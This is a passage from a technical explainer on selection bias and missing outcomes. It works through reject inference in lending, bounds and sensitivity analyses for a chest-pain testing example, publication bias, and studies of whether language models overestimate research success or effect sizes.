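| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Heckman's two-step method was no better than ignoring rejected applicants at reducing the share of bad loans, since the difference of 0.07 percentage points is smaller than the standard error. The bivariate probit did much worse than ignoring them. It had to handle 2,409 noisy features, while the two-step method used a more flexible machine-learning model for repayment. The team's own method, which estimates outcomes for a carefully selected set of rejected applicants instead of all of them, performed best. It reduced the share of bad loans by 1.8 percentage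 points, which is useful for a lender but small compared with the 27-point gap between accepted and random borrowers.

Heckman's selection model failed at Monedo, probably because Monedo approved loans automatically, which left little private information to correct for. Kozodoi and colleagues tested this explanation in a simulation in which staff sometimes overrode the scorecard using a hidden feature. They found that Heckman's model did poorly when overrides were rare but beat their own method when staff overrode more than 20% of decisions. A bank with experienced loan officers might therefore still benefit from Heckman's model.

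Accounting for rejected applicants helped much more in judging a scorecard than in training it. When the researchers estimated a scorecard's AUC from accepted applicants alone, the typical error was 0.123. The error fell to 0.011 when they included rejected applicants and repeatedly filled in their unknown outcomes according to estimated chances of default. Using the better estimates to choose how many applicants to accept raised the expected return by up to 5.67 cents per dollar lent, compared with up to 2.07 cents from better training. The filled-in outcomes came from an imperfect scorecard, and in simulations the estimates became less accurate when outcomes were missing not at random, though they remained much more accurate than estimates from accepted applicants alone.

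Newer work gives more reasons to check which measure a reported gain is based on. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* finds a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and a measure designed for reject inference. Bücker cites 2026 research by Scarone and Baeza-Yates in which repeated retraining with reject inference could raise accuracy while recall, the share of true cases that a model catches, collapsed. In payment fraud, *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a language model to write the rules by which a fraud-blocking system learns from both approved and blocked payments. The system's precision, weighted by the money at stake, averaged 3.36 percentage points higher than that of a version that learned only from approved payments. The paper warns that the method may pass on the old system's bias if that system blocked payments for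 reasons that newer fraud scores can't detect.

### When to trust a selection model

A selection model is worth considering when people make many of the decisions using information they don't record. Weighting or a good prediction model is the better starting point if software makes nearly all the decisions from stored data and every kind of case had a reasonable chance of selection.

The user should then ask which variable serves as the exclusion or shadow variable, and have someone who knows the process explain why it qualifies. For example, if patients see whichever doctor is free, there is reason to believe that the choice of doctor is unrelated to how ill a patient is. A high p-value in the selection model doesn't provide such a reason, as the months-at-address example shows. If the model relies on a known disease rate instead, the user should check that the rate comes from the same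 kind of population and doesn't depend on the same doctors' testing habits.

How much the variable changes the share of cases observed also matters. With groups of doctors who test 20% and 60% of patients, the model has to extrapolate to the last 40%. Suppose a third group tests 90% of similar patients and finds the disease in 16% of all patients, tested or not. Going from 60% to 90% tested then adds only one case per 30 extra tests. If the disease is no more common among the last 10% of patients than among those 30%, the overall rate is at most 16.3%, and the hospital can decide against testing everyone without choosing between a bivariate probit and a straight line.

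Where no such group exists, the developer should fit several plausible shapes and report the decision under each. If the model gives 16% under one shape and 21% under another, and the threshold for the decision is 20%, the decision remains unsettled. The developer should also use outcomes from a random sample like Monedo's to compare the model with one that ignores the missing cases. Without that comparison, a selection model's estimate is better treated as one scenario for the unseen cases than as a measurement.

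## Sensitivity analysis: how different the unseen cases must be to change the decision

A selection model gives the hospital one estimate of the disease rate, but only after someone chooses a shape or a special variable to rely on. A sensitivity analysis starts from the decision instead. The analyst works out how different the untested patients would have to be from the tested ones to change it, and considers whether a difference that large is plausible.

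### Worst-case bounds

The widest range of answers comes from assuming nothing about the unseen cases. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains this approach, which he first proposed in 1989. It splits the overall rate into a seen part and an unseen part. In the chest-pain example, doctors test 400 of 1,000 patients and find 120 cases, so

$$P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 \mid R=1)\,P(R=1) + P(Y=1 \mid R=0)\,P(R=0) = 0.3 \times 0.4 + p \times 0.6,$$

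where $p$ is the unknown disease rate among untested patients. If none of them is sick, the overall rate is 12%, and if all of them are, it is 72%. The range is 60 percentage points wide because 60% of patients have no result. Only testing a larger share of patients would make it narrower.

Statisticians have long complained that such ranges are too wide. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed similar ranges for surveys in 1954, but Cochran later concluded that they were too conservative to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the same complaint about comparisons of two treatments. For a yes-or-no outcome, the worst-case range for the difference between them is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero.

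Manski replies that a wide range accurately reflects what the data establish, and that any narrower range depends on an added assumption. He thinks MAR is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. That may be too harsh, since MAR did well in the Slovenian survey. Even so, his method lets the hospital add assumptions one at a time and see which one settles the decision.

| What the hospital assumes | Overall disease rate |
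| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12% to 72% |
| High-testing and low-testing doctors see equally sick patients | 15% to 55% |
| Also, high-testing doctors would test everyone low-testing doctors would, and the patients they leave untested are no likelier to be sick than their extra tested ones | 15% to 21% |

The second row uses the two groups of doctors as an exclusion variable. High-testing doctors find 75 cases among their 500 patients and leave 200 untested, so the rate among their patients is between 15% and 55%. Low-testing doctors find 45 cases and leave 400 untested, so the rate among theirs is between 9% and 89%. If both groups see equally sick patients, the true rate must be in both ranges.

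Here the overlap is the narrower range, but it needn't be. Manski gives an example with three clinicians whose patients' survival rates lie between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. The overlap is 50% to 60%, and the two widest ranges determine it. If the ranges had not overlapped, the clinicians could not have been seeing similar patients.

In the third row, the 200 patients whom even high-testing doctors don't test include at most 30 cases, the same 15% rate as in those doctors' extra tests. The overall rate reaches the hospital's 20% threshold only if at least 25 of these 200 patients (12.5%) are sick. To make the decision, the hospital would have to know whether the rate among these patients is between 12.5% and 15% or below 12.5%.

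### Limiting the difference with Γ

Many hospitals can't compare doctors in this way, but they can still assume a limit on how much tested and untested patients differ. Let the sensitivity parameter Γ (gamma) be the largest ratio the hospital allows between the odds of disease in the two groups, in either direction. Setting Γ to 1 assumes that both groups have the same disease rate, while leaving Γ unlimited gives the worst-case bounds again.

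Among tested patients, the odds of disease are 30 to 70, or 0.43. At Γ = 2, the odds among untested patients can range from 0.21 to 0.86, so their disease rate can range from 17.6% to 46.2%. Putting these values of $p$ into the formula above gives an overall rate between 22.6% and 39.7%.

The hospital can also apply the limit separately to patients with abnormal and normal ECGs. Among tested patients, 40% of those with an abnormal ECG and 15% of those with a normal one have the disease. Of the 600 untested patients, 60 have an abnormal ECG and 540 have a normal one.

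| Γ | Overall rate, ignoring the ECG | Overall rate, comparing patients with the same ECG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 22.6% to 39.7% | 17.9% to 29.5% |
| 3 | 19.5% to 45.8% | 16.1% to 34.7% |
| No limit | 12% to 72% | 12% to 72% |
| Tipping point for the 20% rule | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The tipping point is the smallest Γ at which the decision could change. In both columns it corresponds to 80 cases among the 600 untested patients, since 120 + 80 makes 200 cases, or 20%. The tipping points differ because the expected number of cases among the untested differs. An analyst who ignores the ECGs expects 180, so it takes a large unrecorded difference to bring the number down to 80. The ECGs alone lower the expected number to 105, so unrecorded differences only have to account for the other 25. The decision to test everyone therefore looks more robust in the first column only because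 that analysis ignores the ECGs, which count against it.

Both tipping points also exclude sampling error. With 400 tests, the true rate among patients like the tested ones could be as low as 25.5%, which would make the tipping point in the first column about 1.8. In the second column, the margin of error around 22.5% is about 3 points, so the true rate could be below 20% even if doctors had no private information.

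A hospital that knows the direction of the bias can drop one side of each range. If it is confident that untested patients are no sicker than tested ones with the same ECG, the range at Γ = 3 is 16.1% to 22.5%. This rules out the figures in the thirties but still doesn't settle the decision.

### The same idea in other units

Researchers have invented several sensitivity parameters, and reports on advisors may use any of them. For a yes-or-no outcome, they are closely related.

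Delta adjustment is common in clinical trials. An analyst fills in the missing results as if they were MAR, shifts them by an amount δ, and repeats the analysis for several values of δ. This is a simple pattern-mixture model, which describes the outcome separately for cases with and without a result, then combines the two groups in their actual proportions. A selection model instead describes how the chance of observing an outcome depends on its value.

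A sensitivity analysis can change the spread of the missing values instead of shifting them. *Emputation* (2026), which fills gaps with a neural network, multiplies the assumed distribution of the missing values by $\exp(-\rho\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2)$, where $\mu$ is their expected value. A positive $\rho$ pulls the missing values towards $\mu$, and a negative one spreads them out. The paper's main findings hold under this check. But a sensitivity analysis covers only the kind of difference that its parameter can represent. If the distribution is symmetric, $\rho$ doesn't change the average, so the check doesn't test what would happen if the missing values were mostly lower than expected.

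Two other models describe the doctors' choices instead of the patients' results. Rosenbaum's model limits the ratio between the odds of getting a test for two patients with the same record but different unrecorded characteristics. The marginal sensitivity model limits the ratio between a patient's odds of getting a test given the record alone and the odds given both the record and the true result. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (Shen, Bacak and Kennedy, 2026) defines both models for treatments, and the same definitions work for tests.

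The table gives each parameter's value when 80 of the 600 untested patients are sick and the analyst ignores the ECG. In that case, doctors have tested 120 of the 200 sick patients (60%) and 280 of the 800 healthy ones (35%).

| Parameter | What it compares | Value at the tipping point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Γ, as used here | Odds of disease among tested and untested patients | 2.8 |
| Delta | Disease rate among untested patients minus the rate among tested ones | −16.7 percentage points |
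| Ratio of rates | Disease rate among tested patients divided by the rate among untested ones | 2.25 |
| Rosenbaum's model | Odds of a test for two patients with the same record | At least 2.8 |
| Marginal sensitivity model | Odds of a test with and without knowing the true result | 2.25 |

A tipping point of 2.25 in one report may therefore mean the same as 2.8 in another. The entry for Rosenbaum's model has "at least" because the model limits the largest difference in the odds of being tested between any two patients. If doctors always test people who are grey and sweating, those patients' odds of a test are infinite, and so is the true value of Rosenbaum's parameter. The odds of disease in the tested and untested groups may still differ only moderately, because few patients are grey and sweating.

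The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a treatment's apparent effect. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, it equals $RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$. In the British heart-failure records, for example, matched patients who started digoxin had 1.29 times the risk of death of those who didn't, although trials found no difference. The E-value is 1.9, so an unrecorded factor could explain the whole increase if it made death 1.9 times as likely and was 1.9 times as common among people who started the drug. Severe heart failure could easily be such a factor.

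*A General Approach to Relaxing Unconfoundedness* (Masten, Poirier and Ren, 2025) points out that mathematically related checks don't necessarily provide independent evidence. The five rows of the table above describe one set of patients, so an advisor that passes all five has in effect passed one test. The paper also notes that VanderWeele and Ding's bounds can be wider than their assumptions require, and that later work has tightened them.

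### Bounds on the accuracy of a risk score

The same reasoning applies to an advisor's accuracy. The advisor that flags everyone with an abnormal ECG catches 80% of the sick patients whom doctors tested, but only 53% of all sick patients if results are MAR given the ECG. At Γ = 2, the second figure could be from 40% to 66%. The low end assumes that untested patients are sicker than tested ones if their ECG is normal and healthier if it is abnormal, and the high end assumes the reverse. For the advisor to catch 80% of all sick patients, Γ would have to be about 7.5, and private information would have to affect who gets tested in opposite directions for the two kinds of ECG. That is hard to believe, so the developer's figure of 80% is almost certainly too high.

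In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Ashesh Rambachan, Amanda Coston and Edward Kennedy turn this into a general method. For cases with a given record $x$, let $\mu_1(x)$ be the rate of the outcome among seen cases, $\pi_0(x)$ the share of cases that are unseen, and $\delta(x)$ the rate among unseen cases minus the rate among seen ones. The overall rate is then

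$$\mu^*(x) = \mu_1(x) + \pi_0(x)\,\delta(x).$$

The user sets a lower and an upper limit on $\delta(x)$. For a measure that is a simple average over cases, such as squared error, the method finds the worst and best possible values by setting $\delta(x)$ to whichever limit produces each. The share of true cases that a score catches is harder to bound because the unseen cases affect both the number caught and the total number of true cases, so the researchers find its limits with linear programming.

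They prefer to assume limits on the outcomes of unseen cases rather than on the odds of past decisions, because it is difficult to reason about what influenced a judge or doctor years ago. They usually limit a ratio of rates, assuming, for example, that unseen cases are at most twice as likely to default as seen cases with the same record.

They applied the method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. They trained a risk score on the funded loans. Assuming unfunded applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as funded ones with the same record, the score's AUC was 0.637. If unfunded applicants could have been up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575, which is only a little better than guessing, to 0.705.

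The score's squared error was 24.2% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those above. This gap could result from seeing only funded loans, but for the two income groups' ranges to overlap, unfunded applicants would have to be up to 1.69 times as likely to default as comparable funded ones. Even then, the gap would close only if the higher-income group were near its worst case and the lower-income group near its best, so the figure of 1.69 understates how robust the finding is. When the researchers compared AUCs instead, they found almost no gap between the income groups (0.603 for higher incomes and 0.616 for lower ones).

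These ranges assume that unfunded applicants are never safer than funded ones with the same record. That is doubtful here, because some applicants may have turned the loan down, perhaps for a better offer from another bank, and people with better offers may well be safer borrowers. Allowing for such applicants would widen the ranges.

Private information can also change which applicants a lender should prefer. Suppose two applicants each have a 2% predicted risk, but the bank funds 90% of applications like the first and 10% of applications like the second. If unfunded applicants may be up to twice as risky as funded ones, the upper limit on risk is 2.2% for the first applicant and 3.8% for the second. A cautious lender would prefer the first, although their ordinary scores are equal. In the Australian data, a lender that funded only the safest third of applications would change its decision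 on 10.1% of all applications if it ranked them by the upper limit.

The limits sometimes come from a substitute outcome that is recorded for everyone. The paper's version assumes that the substitute agrees with the true outcome equally often in seen and unseen cases. Suppose that cardiac events within 30 days agree with the test result for 80% of tested patients, and that 4% of untested patients have such an event. The disease rate among the untested must then be between 16% and 24%. This narrow range depends mostly on the assumption of equal agreement. Most disagreements probably come from sick patients who haven't had an event yet. If untested patients are healthier, they will have fewer such disagreements, so assuming equal agreement nearly amounts to assuming that they are sick.

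A regulator may also want to know whether an alternative to the current advisor would be more accurate without being less fair. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that one can sometimes answer this without assuming any limit on private information. It measures accuracy by the share of yes-or-no decisions that are wrong, and fairness by how close two groups' rates of "yes" decisions are. The method fills in every missing outcome as if the current advisor were right about it. If another rule is still more accurate for both groups and no less fair, that result holds whatever the missing outcomes really are. The paper also shows how to construct the rule with the largest guaranteed improvement.

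This test is hard to pass when many outcomes are missing. Roughly, reversing the decision for one kind of patient is guaranteed to be an improvement only if more than half of all such patients, tested or not, have a seen result that contradicts the current decision. In the chest-pain example, doctors left 540 of the 700 patients with a normal ECG untested and found 24 cases among the rest, so nobody could guarantee that a different decision about these patients would be more accurate. The method should be more useful where only a small share of outcomes is missing. The October 2026 draft does not yet apply it to real data.

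### Is the range of Γ arbitrary?

An obvious objection is that someone has to choose how large a Γ to consider. An analyst who likes the current advisor can stop at 1.3, and one who dislikes it can go to 5. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) acknowledges that justifying a range is challenging.

The most popular reply is benchmarking. The analyst hides a recorded variable, measures how much difference that makes, and uses the result to gauge how much an unrecorded variable might matter. If the hospital hid the ECG, for instance, it could no longer explain why tested patients have a 30% disease rate while the ECGs imply 17.5% for untested ones, an odds ratio of 2.0. On a logarithmic scale, unrecorded information only about half as strong as the ECG would reach the tipping point of Γ = 1.4. This comparison is more helpful to a doctor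 than the value of Γ alone.

But the choice of variable matters a lot. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) warn in *Calibrated sensitivity models* that researchers sometimes don't justify their choice, and that someone could pick weak variables to make a result look robust. Hiding one variable at a time can also mislead if several are similar. If the hospital had recorded both a doctor's and a computer's reading of the ECG, hiding either one would make almost no difference, and the ECG would seem unimportant.

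McClean, Branson and Kennedy propose building the benchmark into the model by limiting the effect of unrecorded factors to a multiple of the effect of recorded ones. The analysis can then include uncertainty in the benchmark, which can make a conclusion look more or less robust. The method doesn't show which multiple is realistic. According to *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025), benchmarks imply no limit on the real unrecorded factor without a strong assumption that it resembles the recorded ones. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) also cautions against using benchmarks to rule out confounding.

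Selective labels give a particular reason to doubt such benchmarks. Doctors look at the patient because the record doesn't tell them enough, so what they see may well matter more than what is in the file. In the version of the example where doctors also go by how patients look, the odds of disease differ by a factor of 4.3 among patients with an abnormal ECG and 3.4 among those with a normal one, so the ECG benchmark of 2.0 would have been much too low.

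The doctors' own choices would give a better benchmark. Among patients with an abnormal ECG, the disease rate was 47% in those even low-testing doctors tested and 20% in the extra patients only high-testing doctors tested. The odds differ by a factor of 3.5, which measures how strongly doctors select on things the ECG doesn't show. This estimate rests on few patients and on the same assumptions as the doctor comparison, and the patients nobody tests could differ by more or less. Still, it suggests that a tipping point of 1.4 offers little protection.

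Experts can also help judge how different the unseen cases might be. *Sensitivity analysis method in the presence of a missing not at random* (2025) took this approach with Canadian trauma records in which some patients had no coma score. The researchers combined expert opinion with a diagnostic check to choose two shifts in the missing scores, each moving patients towards one of the extreme categories. They then tried three scenarios, one with different shifts in different provinces. The comparison between provinces, which was the purpose of the study, hardly changed in any scenario.

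Experts find it easier to estimate how many patients have a disease than to estimate a parameter such as Γ, so a hospital could ask them how many of 100 untested patients with a normal ECG have heart disease, given that 15 of 100 tested ones do. The decision changes at about 11. The doctors who sent these patients home are the natural people to ask, but they seldom learn what happened next. If they have been overlooking a type of heart disease, they will leave it out of their estimates too. Asking doctors from several hospitals may help a little, but they could all be overlooking the same type.

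The remaining reply is to report only the tipping point, without choosing a range. This is honest, but the reader must still decide whether 1.4 is large, which was the original difficulty. "Tipping point" also has several meanings. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) allows it to mean either the point where a result stops being statistically significant or the point where the estimated benefit itself disappears. In *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), it is the smallest shift that changes whether the 95% interval for any of five quantities excludes zero. Neither definition matches the hospital's problem, where the decision depends on whether the disease rate reaches 20%.

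All of the replies still require judgement, but they make it harder to hide, especially if the analyst commits to a range before seeing the results, as the paper on time-to-event endpoints recommends. Sometimes the judgement is easy. If a decision would change only at Γ = 20, for example, most people would be reassured without a benchmark.

### What to tell the decision-maker

If the plausible range includes its 20% threshold, the hospital still has to decide whether to test everyone. Manski favours minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Suppose each percentage point on the wrong side of the threshold is equally bad. With a range of 15% to 21%, testing everyone could be wrong by 5 points and not testing everyone could be wrong by 1, so the hospital shouldn't test everyone. With the worst-case range of 12% to 72%, those possible mistakes become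 8 and 52 points, so it should test everyone.

The second answer depends heavily on the possibility that nearly every untested patient is sick, which no doctor would believe. Minimax regret is therefore sensible only after the hospital has narrowed the range as far as it credibly can. It improves on a significance test by accounting for the size of the possible losses.

A report on the chest-pain advisor should give the person who decides at least the following:

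- **The number that matters.** Doctors didn't test 600 of the 1,000 patients. Testing everyone is right if at least 80 of the 600 have heart disease. Their ECGs suggest 105, with a margin of error of about 30.
- **The ranges, with their assumptions in words.** The disease rate is between 12% and 72% with no assumptions, and between 15% and 21% under the assumptions about the two groups of doctors. The report should name someone who knows the emergency department and finds those assumptions believable, or say that nobody does.
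- **The tipping point and what it compares.** The decision changes if the odds of disease are 1.4 times as high in tested patients as in untested patients with the same ECG. Differences between doctors suggest that the real ratio could be around 3.5.
- **Who chose the range of Γ and the benchmarks, and when.** A range chosen after seeing the results deserves less trust.
- **The advisor's accuracy as a range.** It catches 80% of sick patients among those tested, but between 40% and 66% of all sick patients at Γ = 2. If the advisor affects different groups of patients, each needs its own range.
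- **A recommendation and the rule behind it.** Here, minimax regret with the 15% to 21% range favours not testing everyone. If the hospital rejects the assumptions behind that range, the analysis doesn't settle the matter, and the report should say so and propose which of the 600 patients to test next.

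## Studies and documents that never reach the advisor

An advisor that is trained on scientific literature, or searches it to answer a question, usually has no count of the missing results, whereas the hospital in the chest-pain example knew that 600 patients had no result.

Suppose researchers run 1,000 trials of new drugs, and 200 succeed. They publish 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, or 180 successes and 240 failures. An advisor that has read all 420 papers will put the next trial's chance of success at 43%, although the true rate is 20%. The unpublished results are missing not at random (MNAR), because a trial's result affects whether it is published.

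Anyone who knew the publication rates could correct this bias with inverse-probability weighting. Each published success counts as 1/0.9 trials and each published failure as 1/0.3, which recovers the original 200 successes and 800 failures. Estimating the success rate requires only the ratio of the two publication rates. The odds of success among published trials are 180 to 240, or 0.75. Dividing by the ratio of 3 gives odds of 0.25, or a success rate of 20%. If the ratio were 2, the true rate would be 27%, and if it were 5, the rate would be 13%. For a funder who backs trials with at least a 25% chance of success, the tipping point is a ratio of 2.25, above which the true rate would be too low to fund.

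A complete register of trials would help even without the rates, because the funder would know that 580 trials are unpublished and that the success rate must be between 18% and 76%.

### Estimating publication rates from published studies

When nobody knows the rates, statisticians try to estimate them from the studies that did appear. Larry Hedges and Jack Vevea developed weight-function models for this in the 1990s. Suppose a study of a true effect $\theta$ produces an estimate $x$ with standard error $s$. Among published studies, the density of the estimates is

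$$f(x \mid \text{published}) = \frac{w(x/s)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{x-\theta}{s}\right)}{\int w(t/s)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{t-\theta}{s}\right)dt}.$$

The function $w$ is the relative chance of publication, which usually jumps at the thresholds for statistical significance and stays flat between them. Fitting the model means finding the $\theta$ and $w$ that best match the published estimates, and most versions also let the true effect vary between studies. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) simulates a simple $w$ in which every study with a significant positive effect is published and each other study is published with probability $1/\eta$. The drug trials follow the same pattern with $\eta = 3$.

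The jump in $w$ makes estimation possible. Suppose 1,000 studies each have a true effect equal to one standard error, and an estimate counts as significant above 1.96 standard errors. About 55 studies will fall just short (between 1.76 and 1.96) and about 46 just past (between 1.96 and 2.16). If $\eta = 3$, readers see about 18 of the first group and all 46 of the second. A smooth bell curve can't produce such a jump, so in the model, selective publication accounts for it. The average published effect is 1.38 standard errors, and a successful correction lowers the estimate to the true value of 1.

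But researchers can create the same jump without hiding any studies. If 26 of the 55 who fell just short tried other analyses until the result became significant, readers would see 29 results just below the threshold and 72 just above it, nearly the same ratio. The model would then infer that studies are missing when none are. The model also needs many studies. A review of ten trials may contain none near the threshold, and the answer then depends mostly on the assumed bell curve, much as Heckman's model depends on its assumed shape when there is no exclusion variable.

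In 2019 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy showed how replications can reveal the publication rates. Suppose a team repeats 120 studies at their original size. Without selection, an original and its replication are interchangeable, so there should be as many pairs in which only the original was significant as pairs in which only the replication was, say 30 of each. If insignificant originals are a third as likely to be published as significant ones, the counts become 30 and 10, and their ratio shows the threefold difference in publication rates. This works whatever the true effects are, as long as the replications study the same effects as the originals. If a drug works less well in the replicators' patients, there will be more pairs in which only the original was significant, even if every study is published. The simulations in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*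 shift the average effects in the replications for this reason.

Andrews and Kasy's other method needs no replications. It compares precise studies with imprecise ones. Without selective publication, the imprecise studies' estimates should be more spread out but otherwise similar. This assumes that a study's precision is unrelated to the true effect, which is often not the case for small trials. For example, they may recruit sicker patients, who benefit more.

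John Copas's model, from about the same time as Hedges and Vevea's, is a version of Heckman's. A study's chance of publication rises with its precision, and $\rho$ is the correlation between its random error and the unrecorded reasons for publishing it. Published estimates with standard error $s$ are too high by $\rho s \lambda$ on average, where $\lambda$ is the inverse Mills ratio from Heckman's model. With $\rho = 0.5$, small studies with a standard error of 0.2 and a 40% chance of publication overstate the effect by about 0.10, compared with about 0.005 for large studies with a standard error of 0.05 and a 90% chance.

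Published studies reveal little about how many unpublished ones exist, so Copas recommended trying a range of publication probabilities and reporting how the estimated effect changes. His method is therefore a sensitivity analysis, and whoever uses it has to justify the range. It will also treat a real difference in effect between small and large studies as a sign of selective publication.

### How strong the filter is

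A high share of positive results doesn't prove that failures are missing, because researchers may mostly test ideas they have good reason to believe. Comparing published studies with a fuller list provides stronger evidence, as in the newspaper and court examples.

In a 2014 study, Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed survey experiments that had all gone through one American research programme, so they could count the ones that were never published. According to Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, the publication rate was 40 percentage points higher for studies with strong results than for those with null results, and the share that researchers wrote up at all was 60 points higher. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, reports that about two-thirds of the null results were never written up. Much of the loss therefore happens before any journal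 editor sees a paper.

The ratio the funder needs depends on the rates at which strong and null results appear, not just on the 40-point gap between them. If 60% of strong results and 20% of null results appear, the ratio is 3. If the rates are 100% and 60%, it is about 1.7, which is below the funder's tipping point.

In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 152 standard psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, a study Lee also describes. Journals accept a Registered Report before the results are in, so a null result can't stop publication. Of the standard papers, 96% reported positive results, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports. If both groups had tested equally promising ideas, a positive result would have been about 31 times as likely as a null result to reach a standard paper.

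That figure is probably too high as an estimate of how many studies are missing. Lee calls the comparison a controlled test, but researchers choose which format to use, and they may use Registered Reports for riskier ideas or for repeating doubtful findings. Some of the difference must also come from researchers who reanalysed their data until a null result turned positive. Those studies were published, but with the wrong result, and reweighting papers won't fix that. In an example Lee cites from computing, 93% of 82 articles on machine-learning methods for fluid equations reported beating the standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons.

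Neither study covers drug trials, which have public registers, so the funder shouldn't use either study's ratio. But together the studies make it hard to defend a ratio of 1, which an advisor assumes if it treats the published success rate as the true rate.

The same filtering happens outside science. Bankrupt companies drop out of stock-market data and the news. If 90 of 100 companies return 8% and the other 10 lose everything, the average return is −2.8%, but an advisor with data on only the survivors will estimate it at 8%. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 1.2% discussed this problem.

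### Whether language models inherit the skew

A language model given mostly reports of successes might overestimate how often success occurs. This is plausible, and several recent papers argue for it, but the claim needs supporting measurements.

Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan subtracts a 36% replication rate from an assumed 92% rate of positive results to get 0.56. The rough estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan then assumes that searching, writing and automated reviewing each exaggerate the positive evidence, by factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to 2.18. Chauhan says these factors are first-order estimates, not measurements of a working system. Chauhan also argues that the conclusion holds with smaller factors,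 but this check can't fail, because any factors above 1 multiply to more than 1.

The gap has a more basic problem as a measure of missing studies, because both of its shares count only published hypotheses. Suppose every published result in the drug example is correct. The literature presents 43% of its hypotheses as successful, and 43% of them are, so the gap is zero even though the published success rate is more than double the true rate among all hypotheses. The gap measures how many published findings are wrong, which also matters to an advisor but needs a different remedy.

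Lee proposes an experiment but doesn't run it. Researchers would take 200 to 500 finished clinical trials from the American register ClinicalTrials.gov, show several models only what was known at the start of each trial, and ask for the probability of success. Lee predicts that the models will overestimate the chances of the trials that failed. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would look optimistic if scored only on the failures. If 200 of 1,000 drug trials succeed, a forecaster who gives each a 20% chance is right on average, but 20 points too high for every trial that failed. A fair test would compare the average forecast with the success rate across all the trials.

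*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) reports an experiment close to this one. Four models forecast whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Their average forecasts ranged from 66% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 71% for GPT-5.5, while 75% of the trials were completed. All four were too pessimistic, the opposite of what Lee expects.

However, a completed trial may show that the drug doesn't work, and lack of efficacy or futility was the stated reason for stopping only 15.7% of the stopped trials in Fezzi's larger data set. The sample also contains only trials with posted results. In addition, the models had already learned about many of the trials. Given only the design, without the title or registration number, they returned the exact registration number for 43% to 69% of the trials. Their recall was also skewed towards failure. Of the trials that a model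 recalled as stopped early, between 30% and 53% had actually been completed.

Fezzi also found that the number of patients listed in the register gives away a trial's outcome, which is a problem for anyone who wants to repeat the test. The number looks like part of the design, but the register replaces the planned figure with the actual one once the trial ends, and trials that stopped early typically had about half the patients they had planned. With that number removed, the models' AUCs were between 0.72 and 0.90 on the original trials, and between 0.57 and 0.72 on 136 trials that the register first listed as finished after GPT-5.5's training data ended.

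*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) studies more directly how models weigh evidence. The researchers built 96,000 biological hypotheses from real data, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell. For each hypothesis, a model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that a held-out experiment supports the hypothesis. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their probabilities were generally too low and scored no better than answering 50% every time.

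A model that expects a "no" may have learned something correct about biology, since most combinations of a drug and a gene probably show no effect. It again looks pessimistic here because the researchers had balanced the set so that half the hypotheses were true. Telling the models this improved their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse. The held-out answers come from the same databases as the evidence, so the benchmark can't show the effect of results that never entered those databases.

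The paper also found that every model tended to react too strongly to each new result, which is more worrying for an advisor that reads selected papers. In the worst case, an open model answering without written reasoning multiplied its odds by 10 after a result that should have multiplied them by only about 1.35. The frontier models overreacted less. If the papers that reach a model lean towards positive results, overreacting to each one would add to the error. Igoe and colleagues reduced the overreaction considerably by training a model to give accurate probabilities.

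There is some evidence that language models overestimate the size of effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that they tend to do so for behavioural effects when they simulate experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models forecast results from economists' preregistered research plans. For the three newest models, a forecast 0.10 standard deviations higher was associated with a reported effect only 0.086 to 0.090 higher. This exaggeration is mild, and ordinary forecasting error could produce it without any skew in the literature.

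Those forecasts were otherwise good. The median error of the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. But Vivalt could score only the results that economists had released. The plans yielded 14,103 questions, and most had no unique matching number in the finished papers. If economists tended to leave out disappointing outcomes, the models' forecasts for those outcomes went unscored and the true exaggeration is larger.

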